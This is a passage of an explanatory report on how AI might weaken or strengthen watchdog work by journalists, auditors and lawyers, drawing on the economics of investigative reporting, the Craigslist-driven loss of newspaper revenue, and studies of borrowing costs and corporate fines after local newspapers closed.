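# Could AI hollow out the professions that hold powerful institutions accountable?

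## What watchdog work is and who pays for it

Watchdogs find, document and expose what powerful institutions do wrong, and they work outside those institutions' control. They include newspaper reporters, accountants who audit company books, and lawyers and paralegals who go through an agency's or a company's files for a lawsuit. Voters, investors and courts depend on these professions for much of what they know about failures that institutions would rather keep quiet. Artificial intelligence can now do some of this work, and it also competes for some of the money that has funded the watchdogs. Whether oversight becomes weaker or stronger depends a good deal on who pays them and why.

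Watchdogs are needed because power is delegated. Voters leave policy to legislators, legislators leave discretion to agencies, and agencies leave options to companies. At every stage, people can act in ways that are hard for those above them to see, as the Stanford economist James T. Hamilton explained to Green-Barber (2016) in *How Much is Investigative Journalism Worth?* In his book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), an economic study of investigative reporting, Hamilton defines such reporting as "original work, about substantive issues, that someone wants to keep secret."

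### From noticing to acting

Watchdog work depends on a chain of steps. Someone notices a wrong, and someone documents it well enough to withstand a denial. The finding then reaches the public or a court, and a voter, a regulator or a judge acts on it.

A case from North Carolina shows how the chain can stall. In December 2008 the Raleigh *News & Observer* published a three-day series on the state's probation system, which supervises offenders whom judges have spared prison. Probation officers had to file a report whenever someone under their supervision was charged with a serious crime. Nearly 2,200 of these reports had reached the probation chief's office since January 2003. According to the opening article, *Hamstrung in NC* by Ovaska, Neff and Raynor, they sat unexamined in a file cabinet until reporters asked to see them. The state had the information, but nobody had looked for a pattern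 in it. The reporters counted 580 people who had killed while on probation since the start of 2000, or 17 percent of everyone convicted of murder or voluntary manslaughter in the state. They also found that officers could not locate nearly 14,000 of the 114,000 people under their supervision.

Lawsuits and audits follow the same steps, but different people carry them out. In a lawsuit, an injured client usually notices the problem, and much of the documenting happens in discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents. In an audit, the auditor checks the accounts a company's managers have prepared, and investors and regulators act on the result.

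### Wrongdoing that never happens

Much of the benefit of watchdog work comes from deterrence. An official who expects a reporter to read the contracts may decide against steering one to a relative. There is then no story to publish, and nobody can count the wrongdoing that was prevented.

Economists can sometimes measure the deterrent effect of publicity indirectly, and the best measurement comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a common rule that regional offices would send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A workplace with a penalty just over the cutoff differs little from one just under it, except in the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect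 of publicity on other workplaces nearby. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, and OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to get the same improvement. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), has the same 73 percent figure but puts the equivalent at 40 inspections or more, so the number of inspections should be treated with some caution.

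*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary for general readers, reports that coverage in local news outlets made the press releases more effective, but that workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Publicity seems to need someone who can act on it. Government inspectors had found these violations before any journalist heard of them, so the result is evidence about publicizing violations and much less about uncovering them.

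Effects are smaller in other settings. Brazil's government audits how randomly chosen municipalities use federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2016) that a past audit cut later corruption by 8 percent. They attribute most of the drop to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election.

### Why markets supply too little

Watchdogs' findings are a public good, meaning that people benefit from them whether or not they paid, so markets supply too little of them. One person's knowledge of a fact doesn't use it up for anyone else, and facts can't be copyrighted under US law. Hamilton told ProMarket that a reporter can spend six months finding out what is going on inside a regulatory agency, and somebody else will be repackaging it five minutes after publication. In the data behind *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026),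 a proposal for a market in news facts, the average fact cited in AI answers had appeared at 22.4 publishers. One of them had reported it first, some of the others had reported it independently, and some had picked it up from other coverage.

Exposés sometimes make money for their publishers. In 1858 Frank Leslie's illustrated weekly exposed the New York trade in milk from sick cows that dairies fed on distillery waste, and it gained 50,000 subscribers within a year (Poynter 2016, retelling Hamilton's book). But Leslie could not charge people who benefited from cleaner milk without buying his paper.

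In an interview, CJR's *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017), Hamilton used the North Carolina series to put numbers on the gap. The series took six months and cost $216,500. He estimates that each dollar spent produced $287 in net policy benefits during the first full year of probation reform, or roughly $62 million in total. Only 6 percent of the state's households paid for the printed paper. If the *News & Observer* had kept a tenth of the benefit, it could have hired more than 90 new reporters.

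To make such an estimate, he adds up what the investigation cost, works out what changed because of it, and prices the change with values that government economists use, such as the value of a statistical life. He described this to the American Press Institute as a "partial" benefit-cost analysis. Another of his cases is a *Washington Post* series on police shootings in Washington, DC. In round figures, the series cost $400,000. Fatal shootings fell from 12 to 4 the next year. Eight lives at $9 million each make $72 million, and subtracting $4 million for new police training leaves $68 million. That is $170 for every dollar the newspaper spent, though the book's more careful figure is $143.

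The result depends on the middle step, where Hamilton assumes, for North Carolina, that the newspaper caused the entire fall in probationers' share of the state's murders, from 15 percent to 12 percent. There are good reasons to doubt this. Two students were killed in the spring of 2008, months before the series, and the accused men had received little attention from their probation officers. An internal audit and a federal review followed. In the week the series ran, the state's correction secretary replied in *Response from Secretary Theodis Beck to the News & Observer Series* (Beck, 2008) that the legislature had authorised 26 new probation posts in July, and that killings by probationers had already dropped from an average of 81 a year in the mid-1990s to 61 in 2005–2007. The next governor relied partly on the federal review when she proposed $26.5 million for reforms, according to WRAL's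 *Perdue announces $26.5M in proposed probation reforms*.

Beck had told legislators in October that the trouble was "the failure of two cases out of 117,000." The series made that position hard to hold, and Beck's reply conceded that many offenders had gone without proper supervision. A fair reading is that the two student murders drew attention to the problem and the newspaper showed how widespread it was, so the newspaper still deserves credit for some unknown fraction of the $287.

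Hamilton also picked investigations that had visibly changed something, and most do not change much. He reviewed some 12,000 entries from 1979 to 2010 to the prize contests of Investigative Reporters and Editors, a journalists' association. About 15 percent had led to investigations by others, 6 percent to resignations, and slightly more than 1 percent to new laws. Newsrooms had thought these stories worth entering for a prize, so typical investigations presumably led to such results less often. The *News & Observer* was also an unusual paper. One in ten investigations by Pat Stith, one of its reporters, led to a new state law.

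Suppose, purely for illustration, that the series deserves a tenth of the credit, and that for every investigation that succeeds, nine others of the same cost achieve nothing. The return falls from $287 to about $3 per dollar, close to the ratio of 3.0 that the White House budget office calculated for a Labor Department rule on workplace hazards, one of the comparisons Hamilton offers. So the $287 figure could be a hundred times too high for the average investigation and the work would still be worth paying for. Hamilton's calculation also leaves out deterrence in other agencies whose managers read the series, which would raise the return.

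He has suggested a fairer test, in which a newsroom would list the stories it dropped only for lack of money, wait several years, and compare what happened on those subjects with what happened on the ones it investigated. When he proposed this to a new non-profit outlet, the editor replied that they would probably be too busy to keep the list.

### When an investigation happens

An investigation goes ahead when the money it earns, or the money someone sets aside for it, covers its cost, regardless of how much the public would benefit.

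The words about allotted income matter most, because few investigations have ever paid for themselves. Newspapers relied on cross-subsidy, paying for unprofitable work with income from something else. By Hamilton's account, advertising once supplied 80 percent of their revenue, and 40 percent of that came from classified advertisements, which have since almost disappeared. People selling used cars were helping to pay for a reporter at the statehouse. In the last decades of the twentieth century, profit margins of 30 percent paid for foreign bureaus, new sections and more journalists, according to Reason's *Where Did All the Investigative Journalism Go?*

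AI can lower both the cost and the income, and what happens to oversight depends on which falls faster. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Cost | Income | Does it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $110,000 | Yes |
| AI cuts cost by 40% and income by 30% | $60,000 | $77,000 | Yes, with more to spare |
| AI cuts cost by 40% and income by 60% | $60,000 | $44,000 | No |

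The investigation would save the public the same amount, say $5 million, in all three situations. In the last one, nobody does it, even though it costs the least there.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, reach a similar condition with a formal model of news producers who live on visits from readers. When all the news is truthful, the amount of new information *I* that producers create is

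*I* = [(1 − λ) · *v* / *c*]^(1/(ε − σ))

Here *v* is the value of new information to readers, and *c* measures what it costs to produce. The symbol λ is the share of their searching time that people spend with go-betweens such as AI assistants rather than on the producers' own pages. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise with output (ε) and how quickly readers' interest tapers off (σ). In the paper's illustrative settings the exponent is 1, so output is proportional to the expression in brackets. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 then cuts the factor (1 − λ) by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, and costs would have to fall by a quarter to keep output unchanged.

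In the model, handling information more efficiently has an uncertain effect on output because it lowers both *c* and *v*. It lowers *v* because knowing something first is less of an advantage when everybody knows it a moment later. A rise in λ always reduces output. The settings are illustrative, not measured, and the model leaves out subscriptions, which matter more to newspapers now than they once did. It fits a site funded by advertising better than an audit firm.

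### Three ways of paying

Readers and advertisers pay for the press. This is the most vulnerable way to fund watchdog work, because both can stop paying at any time and neither is specifically buying oversight.

Companies pay for their own audits because the law requires them to, so auditors' fees don't depend on attracting readers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *All About Auditors* (2002) explains that US securities law requires publicly held companies to file financial statements, and that in many cases an independent accountant must audit them. Being paid by the company they audit puts at risk auditors' independence, which is their freedom from financial and personal ties that would discourage an honest finding. In a 1984 case about an accounting firm's working papers, Chief Justice Burger wrote for a unanimous US Supreme Court that the auditor has a "public watchdog" function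 and owes the client no loyalty that conflicts with it. *Accounting's Big Lie*, published by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and corruption, objects that the corporations are the clients and that auditors have strong reasons to keep them happy. Outside auditors of AI companies face the same difficulty.

Legal work is paid for in several ways. Some clients pay by the hour. Others agree to a contingency fee, which gives the lawyer a share of whatever the client wins and nothing if the case fails. Governments and charities fund legal aid for some people who could not otherwise afford a lawyer. Privately funded work depends on how much one client has at stake, so someone whose case would expose a serious abuse but win only small damages may never find a lawyer.

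### Five effects of AI

AI acts on these arrangements in five ways. The most direct is *lost income*, where AI takes the revenue that paid for watchdog work. For example, an assistant answers a question from a newspaper's reporting, and the reader never visits the newspaper. Chan (2026) argues in *AI and the Collapse of the www* that a platform that gives too little weight to where its future material will come from sends its sources too few readers to sustain costly reporting.

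*Replaced tasks* are those that people in these professions were once paid to do and AI now does, such as summarising documents or drafting routine copy. Employers save money, which they may or may not put back into investigations.

*Lost training posts* result when junior tasks disappear, because senior watchdogs learn their work in junior jobs. Newspapers had this problem before AI. By 2016, the average age of reporters winning Pulitzer Prizes for investigative work was nearly a decade higher than in the 1980s.

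*Cheaper investigation* works in the opposite direction, because AI lowers the cost of finding and checking information. A language model could read all the reports in that North Carolina file cabinet in an afternoon, but it could not have made the state hand over the rest of the evidence. Officials refused to release the records of thousands of probationers who had committed serious crimes, and gave the reporters partial files in 24 cases.

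The last effect is a *heavier load*. Institutions use AI to produce more documents and decisions, all of which need checking. If an agency produces ten times as many reports and software lets a reporter read five times as many, the share that gets read falls by half.

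## How American local newspapers lost their income

During the 2000s, websites took most of the classified advertising that had helped pay for American newspapers. The public needed the reporting as much as ever, but the websites did nothing to replace it. This is the closest precedent for the *lost income* that AI may cause for watchdogs, and economists have measured a good part of what followed.

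### The newspaper bundle

In 2000, a local newspaper combined council reports, football scores, film listings and several pages of used-car ads in one package, and people bought it for different parts. In surveys from 1999 to 2001, 63 percent of readers said they read the general news, 38 percent the sports pages and 34 percent the classifieds. These figures come from *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021), a detailed study of how this package broke up.

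American newspapers got most of their income from advertisers. In 2000, they took in $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers. Classified advertising peaked that year at $19.6 billion (MinnPost, 2014), about a third of the combined total. Classifieds made up around 30 percent of income at the average newspaper, according to *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, an article from Stanford's business school (Butts, 2025).

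This worked as a cross-subsidy because a newspaper with no local rival could charge advertisers well above its costs. Reporters and editors valued political stories more than most readers or advertisers did, and they could spend some of the profit on covering politics. People who hadn't asked for political news also saw it, because the stories "were bundled together with the things that you did care about," as Gregory Martin told Butts.

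Craig Newmark founded the advertising site Craigslist in San Francisco in 1995. It stayed in the Bay Area until 2000, then spread to 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Most of its advertisements were free, and it carried no news. In a 2025 article excerpted on Slashdot, Rick Edmonds of Poynter describes dozens of other sites competing for particular kinds of classified advertising. He estimates that newspapers had lost 70 percent of their print classified business by 2010. Three newspaper chains bought CareerBuilder, which copied the job site Monster, but by then the online sites were well ahead. In 2012 newspapers earned $4.6 billion from classifieds, 77 percent less than at the peak.

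The people who placed the advertisements kept much of that money. Seamans, who studied Craigslist with Feng Zhu, estimates that they saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. But the savings were spread in small amounts across many people, who had no reason to spend them on statehouse reporting.

### What happened when Craigslist arrived

The internet changed so much at once that a simple before-and-after comparison would reveal little about the advertising loss. But Craigslist reached different counties in different years, so Djourelova and her co-authors could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places affected by an event with the change in similar places that were not. They followed more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010, using staff lists in the yearbooks of the trade publication *Editor & Publisher*. Craigslist never reached 45 percent of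 these newspapers during the period.

Craigslist does not seem to have picked towns where newspapers were already in trouble, which would have made the comparison misleading. Population and the local supply of broadband explain 37 percent of the variation in when the site arrived. Once the economists allowed for both, newspapers' circulation and staffing did not predict the date. Newmark cared so little about profit that eBay, a minority shareholder, sued him over it. A more commercial founder might have planned the expansion around weak competitors.

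They then made a second comparison, between newspapers that relied heavily on classifieds and newspapers that did not. In simplified form, they estimated

*jobs* = β · *C* + γ · (*C* × *M*) + controls

*C* is 1 once Craigslist has opened a site in the newspaper's home county, and 0 before. *M* is 1 if the newspaper had a dedicated classified advertising manager in 2000, a rough sign that it relied heavily on classifieds. In a sample of 262 newspapers, those with such a manager gave about 35 percent more pages to classifieds than comparable newspapers without one. β measures the change after Craigslist's arrival at newspapers that relied little on classifieds, and γ measures the extra change at those that relied on them heavily. The controls account for lasting differences between newspapers, nationwide changes from year to year, population and broadband.

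The estimate for β is 0.3 jobs, which is not statistically different from zero. The estimate for γ is −3.0 jobs, or 14 percent of the average of 21. Both groups of newspapers faced the internet, but only those with a lot of classified income to lose cut their staff. This difference is the strongest reason to believe that lost advertising caused the cuts. Averaged over all newspapers, the loss was 1.2 jobs, or 6 percent.

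| Outcome | Average level | Extra change at newspapers reliant on classifieds |
|---|---|---|
| Listed jobs | 21.4 | −3.0 (14%) |
| Editors covering politics | 0.63 | −0.15 (24%) |
| Editors covering sports | 1.01 | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Editors covering entertainment | 1.01 | −0.09, no clear effect |
| Articles naming the state's members of Congress and candidates | – | about −30% |
| Circulation per resident | 0.19 | −0.008 (4%) |

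Craigslist had no detectable effect on the number of newspapers or the number of pages they printed, but fewer people were filling those pages.

The economists identified political editors from job titles containing words such as "politics" and "government", but also "city" and "local", so a city editor with many other duties counts as political. The yearbooks also seem to list mainly managers and editors, so the count probably misses most ordinary reporters. The contrast with sports is fairly clear, but the contrast with entertainment is weaker because that estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a sizeable cut there too.

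Political coverage also declined. Djourelova and colleagues searched the archives of over 800 newspapers for the names of members of Congress and candidates from each newspaper's state. After Craigslist arrived, mentions fell by about 30 percent at newspapers that relied on classifieds, compared with the others. Butts, describing the later version of the research, gives an average fall of 12 percent, so the exact size is uncertain. Djourelova and colleagues also used software to sort two million articles by topic, and found less political coverage at the reliant newspapers but no clear change for sports or crime. The share of stories about councils, mayors and boards, arguably the most important subject for a local watchdog, fell by only about 5 percent of its usual level, and the evidence for that drop was statistically weak.

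Newspapers also lost readers. The economists used the early surveys to predict, from traits such as age and education, who would have read the general news and who would have read the classifieds. Readership fell among likely news readers but showed no clear change among likely classified readers. People did not make up for the lost newspaper reading with television, radio or news websites.

Voting changed in ways consistent with people knowing less about their local candidates. The gap between how a county voted for president and how it voted for Congress narrowed by 13 percent, meaning that fewer people split their ticket. Extreme candidates, defined broadly as those whose donors placed them outside the middle half of House candidates in 2000, became 7 percentage points more likely to appear in the general election, though at least one was already on the ballot about three-quarters of the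 time. Turnout showed no clear change.

In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) report the same chain of effects, from advertising to staff, coverage, readers and votes. The evidence is stronger for the early effects than for the later ones, because researchers can count jobs directly but have to infer that thinner coverage changed the votes. The study does not measure how much wrongdoing went unreported.

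### Why the politics desk went first

Martin told Butts he had not expected the cuts to fall so heavily on political reporting. Djourelova and colleagues suggest reasons for this pattern but did not test them separately.

Political reporting is expensive, and it costs as much for 5,000 readers as for 50,000. A reporter needs years to learn how a city budget works and to find officials who will talk. Newspapers can buy national political stories from wire services, which sell each story to many papers, but no wire service covers the county board. In the 2021 version of the study, coverage of the president and party leaders did not fall, which fits this explanation, but Butts reports a decline for national politicians, so the point is not settled.

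The benefits are a public good, and a publisher deciding whom to lay off sees only the part that comes back as revenue. If a newspaper had the industry's mix of income in 2000, with 18 percent coming from readers, losing 4 percent of its circulation would directly cost it about 0.7 percent of its revenue. Advertisers would eventually pay less as well, but the layoffs would look sensible in the first year's accounts.

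Readers also took a while to notice that the newspaper was getting thinner, according to Martin. The cuts therefore saved money immediately but did their damage later, by which time Google and Facebook were taking the display advertising as well. The evidence is mixed on whether newspapers charged their remaining readers more. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2014) found that subscription prices rose at newspapers that relied on classifieds. Djourelova and colleagues, who had data on more newspapers, found no such rise.

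### The count in 2026

Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill journalism school have tracked American newspapers since 2005. About 5,400 remain, mostly weeklies, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). In the 14 months from July 2025 to August 2026, 170 closed, including some that owners merged into other titles, compared with 136 in the 14 months covered by the previous year's report.

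The Medill Local News Initiative (2025) counted 238 US counties with no locally based source of news, which it calls news deserts. That was 26 more than a year earlier, the largest one-year rise in at least five years. Twenty years earlier there were about 150. Another 1,524 counties had only one source in 2025, so more than half of the country's roughly 3,100 counties had one source or none.

Counting counties is a crude way to measure coverage. Dan Kennedy, who writes about the press from Massachusetts, objects in *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) that a town there may have a strong news outlet while the next town has none, which a county count misses. It also misses cuts at newspapers that stay open. The newspapers in the Craigslist study lost staff and political coverage without closing, so each would still have counted as a source of news on Medill's map. Employment figures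 show more of the decline. Poynter (2025), citing Medill's figures, reports that the country has lost more than 270,000 newspaper jobs in two decades, though that total includes jobs other than reporting.

### Southern Illinois

Illinois lost 30 newspapers in the latest count, twice as many as Iowa, the state with the next most losses. Paddock Publications shut more than a dozen of them in June 2026, including *Monday's Pub* in the town of Anna. The closures left a 130-mile stretch across five counties, from Alexander in the west to Edwards in the east, with essentially no local journalism.

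The nearest thing to a replacement is the *Southern Illinoisan*, a regional newspaper based in Marion. It has two people covering sports and three news reporters for an area that Medill compares to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. It publishes online daily and prints three times a week. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, told Medill that the remaining staff do great work but can't cover much. In places like Alexander County, she said, "no one's getting there routinely."

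A reporter from Marion can still drive to a distant county after a scandal breaks. But the first sign of trouble is often something dull, such as a contract that goes to the same bidder three years in a row, and only someone who was there the previous two times will find it odd. The closures also came in a statewide election year, when voters were choosing among candidates who will have to deal with taxes, unfunded pensions and new data centers. Journalism teachers and students at Southern Illinois University have begun to fill some of the gap through a new non-profit outlet, supported by a $100,000 grant.

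### Why newspapers are closing now

Falling revenue looks like the main cause of the closures, though that is a judgment, because Medill does not divide them by cause. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to drop by about 5 percent in 2026, largely because print advertising is shrinking and digital income is growing more slowly. Fewer than one in five Americans pays for news. A weekly with a 5 percent profit margin that can't cut its costs would lose its entire profit in one such year.

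The price of newsprint also rose nearly 18 percent over the past year, about five times the general rate of inflation, as American mills closed or switched to other products. By April the country had one newsprint producer left. If newsprint makes up a tenth of a newspaper's costs (an assumption, since the share varies), the increase raises total costs by a little under 2 percent. That is less than the fall in revenue, but owners had almost nothing in reserve to cover it.

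Small newspapers often close when their owners retire, because many are no longer healthy enough businesses to find a buyer. In 2025 half of the closures were at companies with five or fewer newspapers, while investment firms, the owners that critics usually blame, closed only eight newspapers, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025). The chains have instead been shrinking their newsrooms, with severe layoffs at McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co. in late summer 2026. Dick Tofel, who co-founded the investigative outlet ProPublica, expects the big-city newspapers owned by financial firms to go out of business eventually, and he expects many more failures soon if there is a recession.

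Local television newsrooms are merging, which makes them less likely to make up for some of this loss. *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the ten largest owners control 75 percent of local commercial television newsrooms. *Consolidation City* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2026) describes how mergers have shrunk newsrooms in Indianapolis, where a former producer recalls four viable television newsrooms and two print ones around 2000. Mergers among broadcasters leave fewer competing reporters to notice what a newspaper has stopped covering, though they don't close newspapers.

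### Where the comparison with AI stops

Craigslist took classified advertising from newspapers but didn't offer local news, so people still needed the newspaper to learn what the council had decided. An AI assistant can tell them using the newspaper's own reporting, so it competes for readers as well as advertisers. Newspapers have come to depend more on subscriptions since they lost classified advertising, and AI answers could reduce that income too. In this respect, the Craigslist figures may understate the danger AI poses to newspapers.

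In another respect, the newspaper figures may overstate the effect of AI. Craigslist did not make reporting cheaper, while AI can read a thousand pages of county contracts for very little money. Newspapers made the 14 percent staff cut in response to a loss of income, with no fall in costs to offset it. No historical case combines lost income with lower costs.

Many newspapers also entered the 2000s with large profits, which may be why they responded to Craigslist by cutting staff rather than closing. A similar loss today would fall on weeklies that make hardly any profit, so it would be unwise to read the study's finding about closures as a forecast that newspapers will survive the next shock.

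Most of the decline so far happened too early for AI to have caused it. Classified revenue had fallen by more than three-quarters by 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. Medill's last three annual reports, which cover roughly the period of wide chatbot use, counted 436 closures (130, 136 and 170). Even if AI had caused all of them, it would account for about an eighth of the newspapers lost since 2004. The true share must be much smaller, given newsprint prices, retiring owners and a print advertising slump that began long before chatbots. AI's influence is more likely to show up in the more recent 50 percent drop in visits to local newspapers' websites, which Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) lists among the pressures on them.

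## What happened where newspapers closed

The Craigslist study measured what newspapers lost. Three other studies come closer to measuring what officials and companies did once fewer reporters were watching them. They track places where a daily newspaper closed, looking at the interest local governments pay, the fines companies receive and the corruption charges federal prosecutors file.

*Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) illustrates the fear behind this research with Bell, a poor suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 people. Its newspaper closed in the late 1990s. In July 2010, *Los Angeles Times* reporters found that the town manager, Robert Rizzo, was earning $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 when he started in 1993. The police chief earned 50 percent more than the chief in Los Angeles. Two months later, the district attorney charged eight officials, alleging that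 they had stolen $5.5 million. A local activist said residents had tried to get reporters interested, but "it was impossible." However, Bell might have had a greedy manager even with a newspaper, and plenty of towns without one have honest managers, so researchers have to compare many places to learn anything general.

### What local governments pay to borrow

American cities, counties and school districts borrow by selling municipal bonds. Investors want more interest from a government they think wastes money or one they know little about. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether interest rates rose after a newspaper closed. They report the changes in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

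The study covers 1,596 daily newspapers in 1,266 counties from 1996 to 2015, along with bonds that local governments sold from 1999 onwards. It counts a "closure" when a county's number of dailies fell, which didn't always mean that a newspaper had shut. The main analysis covers 204 closures, all in counties that had three dailies or fewer beforehand. Of the 296 titles that dropped out of the data, 68 had shut or been absorbed by another newspaper, 59 had merged to form a new one, and 152 had only cut back to fewer than four days a week.

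Interest rates fell across the country in these years, so a plain before-and-after comparison would make closures look good for borrowers. Difference-in-differences, the method of the Craigslist study, corrects for this, as the raw averages show:

| Average interest rate on new bonds | Before | Three years or more after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties where a newspaper closed | 4.047% | 3.556% | −0.491 |
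| Matched bonds, same state and year, no closure | 4.062% | 3.526% | −0.536 |
| Difference | | | +0.045 |

Rates fell in both groups, but by 4.5 basis points less where a newspaper had closed. The method depends on the assumption that rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the closures. Most of the disagreement about these studies is over that assumption.

The full analysis also adjusts for each bond's size, length and credit rating, and for the county's population, income and job growth. With these adjustments, the effect was 5.5 basis points on new bonds and 6.4 on bonds already being traded. For revenue bonds, which governments repay from the income of a particular project such as a hospital, the effect on new bonds was 10.6. For general obligation bonds, which they repay from taxes, it was about 2 and could easily have been zero. That pattern makes sense if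 reporters help prevent mismanagement of projects, which directly hurts the holders of revenue bonds. But general obligation bonds make up half of the sample, so half of the bonds show no clear effect.

People often quote a cost of $650,000 per bond issue. Gao and colleagues get it by multiplying the average issue by ten basis points and by ten years:

$65,000,000 × 0.0010 × 10 = $650,000

The $650,000 is a total over the life of the bonds, or about $65,000 a year. It uses ten years, the bonds' average *duration*, which is roughly the average wait for repayment once interest payments are counted. Their average maturity is longer, at 13 years. The figure also uses ten basis points, which is close to the result for revenue bonds. With the 5.5 basis points found for all bonds, the cost is about $358,000. In conference slides, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2018) called the $650,000 a lower bound because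 municipalities take out many loans. That is fair for a government's total borrowing costs, but the figure is somewhat high for one average bond issue.

Newspapers may close in places that are already in decline, where lenders charge more anyway. The economists therefore paired each closure county with a neighbouring county that had a similar population and its own newspaper, since a regional slump should hurt both. Interest rates rose by 6.4 basis points in the closure counties and did not clearly change in the neighbouring ones, a gap of 7.3 basis points. About 82 percent of a newspaper's circulation stays within its county, so the neighbours had mostly kept their own source of news. The comparison is good evidence that a regional slump did not cause the rise, but weaker evidence against trouble confined to one county, such as the departure of a big employer that had bought advertising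 and paid taxes there.

The effect on revenue bonds was also clear only in counties that had three or fewer dailies, where it was 10.3 basis points. Before 2008, when insurers could be trusted to repay investors if a town defaulted, closures had no clear effect on insured bonds. After the financial crisis had ruined or weakened most of the insurers, the effect on insured bonds was 6.6 basis points. Investors seem to have been worried about getting their money back, though this can't show that the missing newspaper was the reason.

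### Craigslist as a natural experiment

The economists also used Craigslist's arrival to find closures unrelated to local finances. They looked at counties within 30 miles of a city where the site had opened, leaving out the city itself because Craigslist started in prosperous places. The site's arrival made a newspaper closure 9.6 percentage points more likely and raised interest rates by 4.2 basis points. With a 90-mile radius, interest rates rose by 6.1 basis points.

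Gao and colleagues describe these four to six basis points as the effect of closures that Craigslist caused. In fact they are the effect of Craigslist arriving, averaged over all the counties nearby, most of which did not lose a newspaper because of it. To get the effect of one closure, the rise in rates has to be divided by the rise in the chance of a closure:

4.2 ÷ 0.096 ≈ 44 basis points

The 90-mile version gives 61 basis points. These estimates are eight to eleven times the main one. In the same data, the gap between top-rated bonds and bonds rated just below investment grade is 42 basis points, and it is hard to believe that losing a newspaper does as much damage as that difference in rating.

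More likely, Craigslist raised borrowing costs even where it didn't close newspapers. The Craigslist study found that newspapers that stayed open cut their political staff, and this calculation would attribute all the resulting harm to the few that shut. If so, the test is decent evidence that losing advertising is bad for local government, but it doesn't reliably measure the effect of a closure.

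### What changed inside government

Gao and colleagues found several signs of worse management after newspapers closed, as we would expect if lenders were right to worry. Governments became more likely to refinance their bonds early, which usually loses money. The yearly chance of this rose by 0.42 percentage points, from the usual 3 percent or so. Governments also sold more bonds through private negotiation with a bank, which tends to cost more than inviting competing bids.

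Government wages also made up a larger share of all wages in the county after a closure, by 1.3 percentage points, or about $1.4 million in the median county. Per resident, taxes were $85 higher and the county deficit was $53 higher. These figures are less reliable than the bond results because the analysis adjusts for national changes from year to year but not for lasting differences between counties. If newspapers closed in counties that had always had large governments, the figures could be higher even if the closures had no effect.

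Part of the rise in interest may also come from investors' lack of information rather than from waste, so even an honest government may pay more when nobody is writing about it. Prices for the same bond varied about 5 percent more after a closure, a sign that traders knew less about what they were buying.

A statistical weakness also affects the headline result. The main analysis includes 348,377 bonds but only 204 closures, and each closure affects a whole county. Bonds from one county share the same economy and the same officials for years. The economists allowed for similarity among bonds in the same issue and among bonds from the same month, but not among all the bonds a county sold over the period, so their margins of error are probably too narrow. An effect of around five basis points is still the best estimate available, but it is more uncertain than the paper reports.

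### The $1.1 billion estimate

An advocacy group for local journalism has turned this result into a national bill. Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* starts from the value of the bonds issued in each state and the share of the state's people who live in a news desert. It then applies a premium of 8.6 basis points, a weighted average taken from the estimates of Gao and colleagues. In outline:

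*extra cost* = *bonds issued* × *share of people in news deserts* × 0.086%

The group adds up the states to get the total. Each step goes beyond the original finding. Gao and colleagues studied counties that lost a daily and excluded the 1,863 counties that had none at any time during the study period. Many of today's news deserts are probably among those, and nobody has shown that they pay a premium. By using the share of people, the group also assumes that governments in news deserts borrow as much per resident as governments elsewhere, which seems unlikely for small rural counties. The group's figure of 8.6 basis points is also well above the 5.5 found for all bonds. Using 5.5 instead would by itself bring the total down to about $700 million.

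Numbers like these can become further distorted as people repeat them. Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News* equates the rise of 5 to 11 basis points with "$85 per person per year." In the original research, $85 is the difference in local taxes, a separate and weaker result.

### Fines at local workplaces

Newspapers watch companies as well as governments. In 2003 the *Rocky Mountain News* broke a story about fraud at Qwest, a Denver telecoms company, and the Securities and Exchange Commission took action against Qwest the following year. The newspaper closed in 2009. In *When the local newspaper leaves town* (2022), Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter studied whether companies break more rules after such closures.

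The study used a database of penalties of $5,000 or more from 44 federal agencies between 2000 and 2017, which covered 26,450 violations at 10,647 factories, stores and other facilities of listed companies. More than half of the violations were for workplace safety. The study compared the three years before a newspaper closure with the three years after. Its comparison group was facilities in places without a closure, including other facilities of the same companies. The main analysis did not count mergers or cuts in print days as closures, which left only 33 closures, affecting 1,357 facilities.

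After a newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. The gap between the two figures may come almost entirely from how Heese and colleagues measured them, though they suggest that the average violation became more serious.

In any given year, more than nine facilities in ten have no fine at all. The researchers wanted to use logarithms, which turn changes into percentages, but zero has no logarithm, so they added one to every number first. Suppose a facility with a clean record gets one fine of the median size, $15,375. Its two measures change like this:

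- violations: ln(1 + 1) − ln(1 + 0) = 0.69
- penalties: ln(1 + 15,375) − ln(1 + 0) = 9.64

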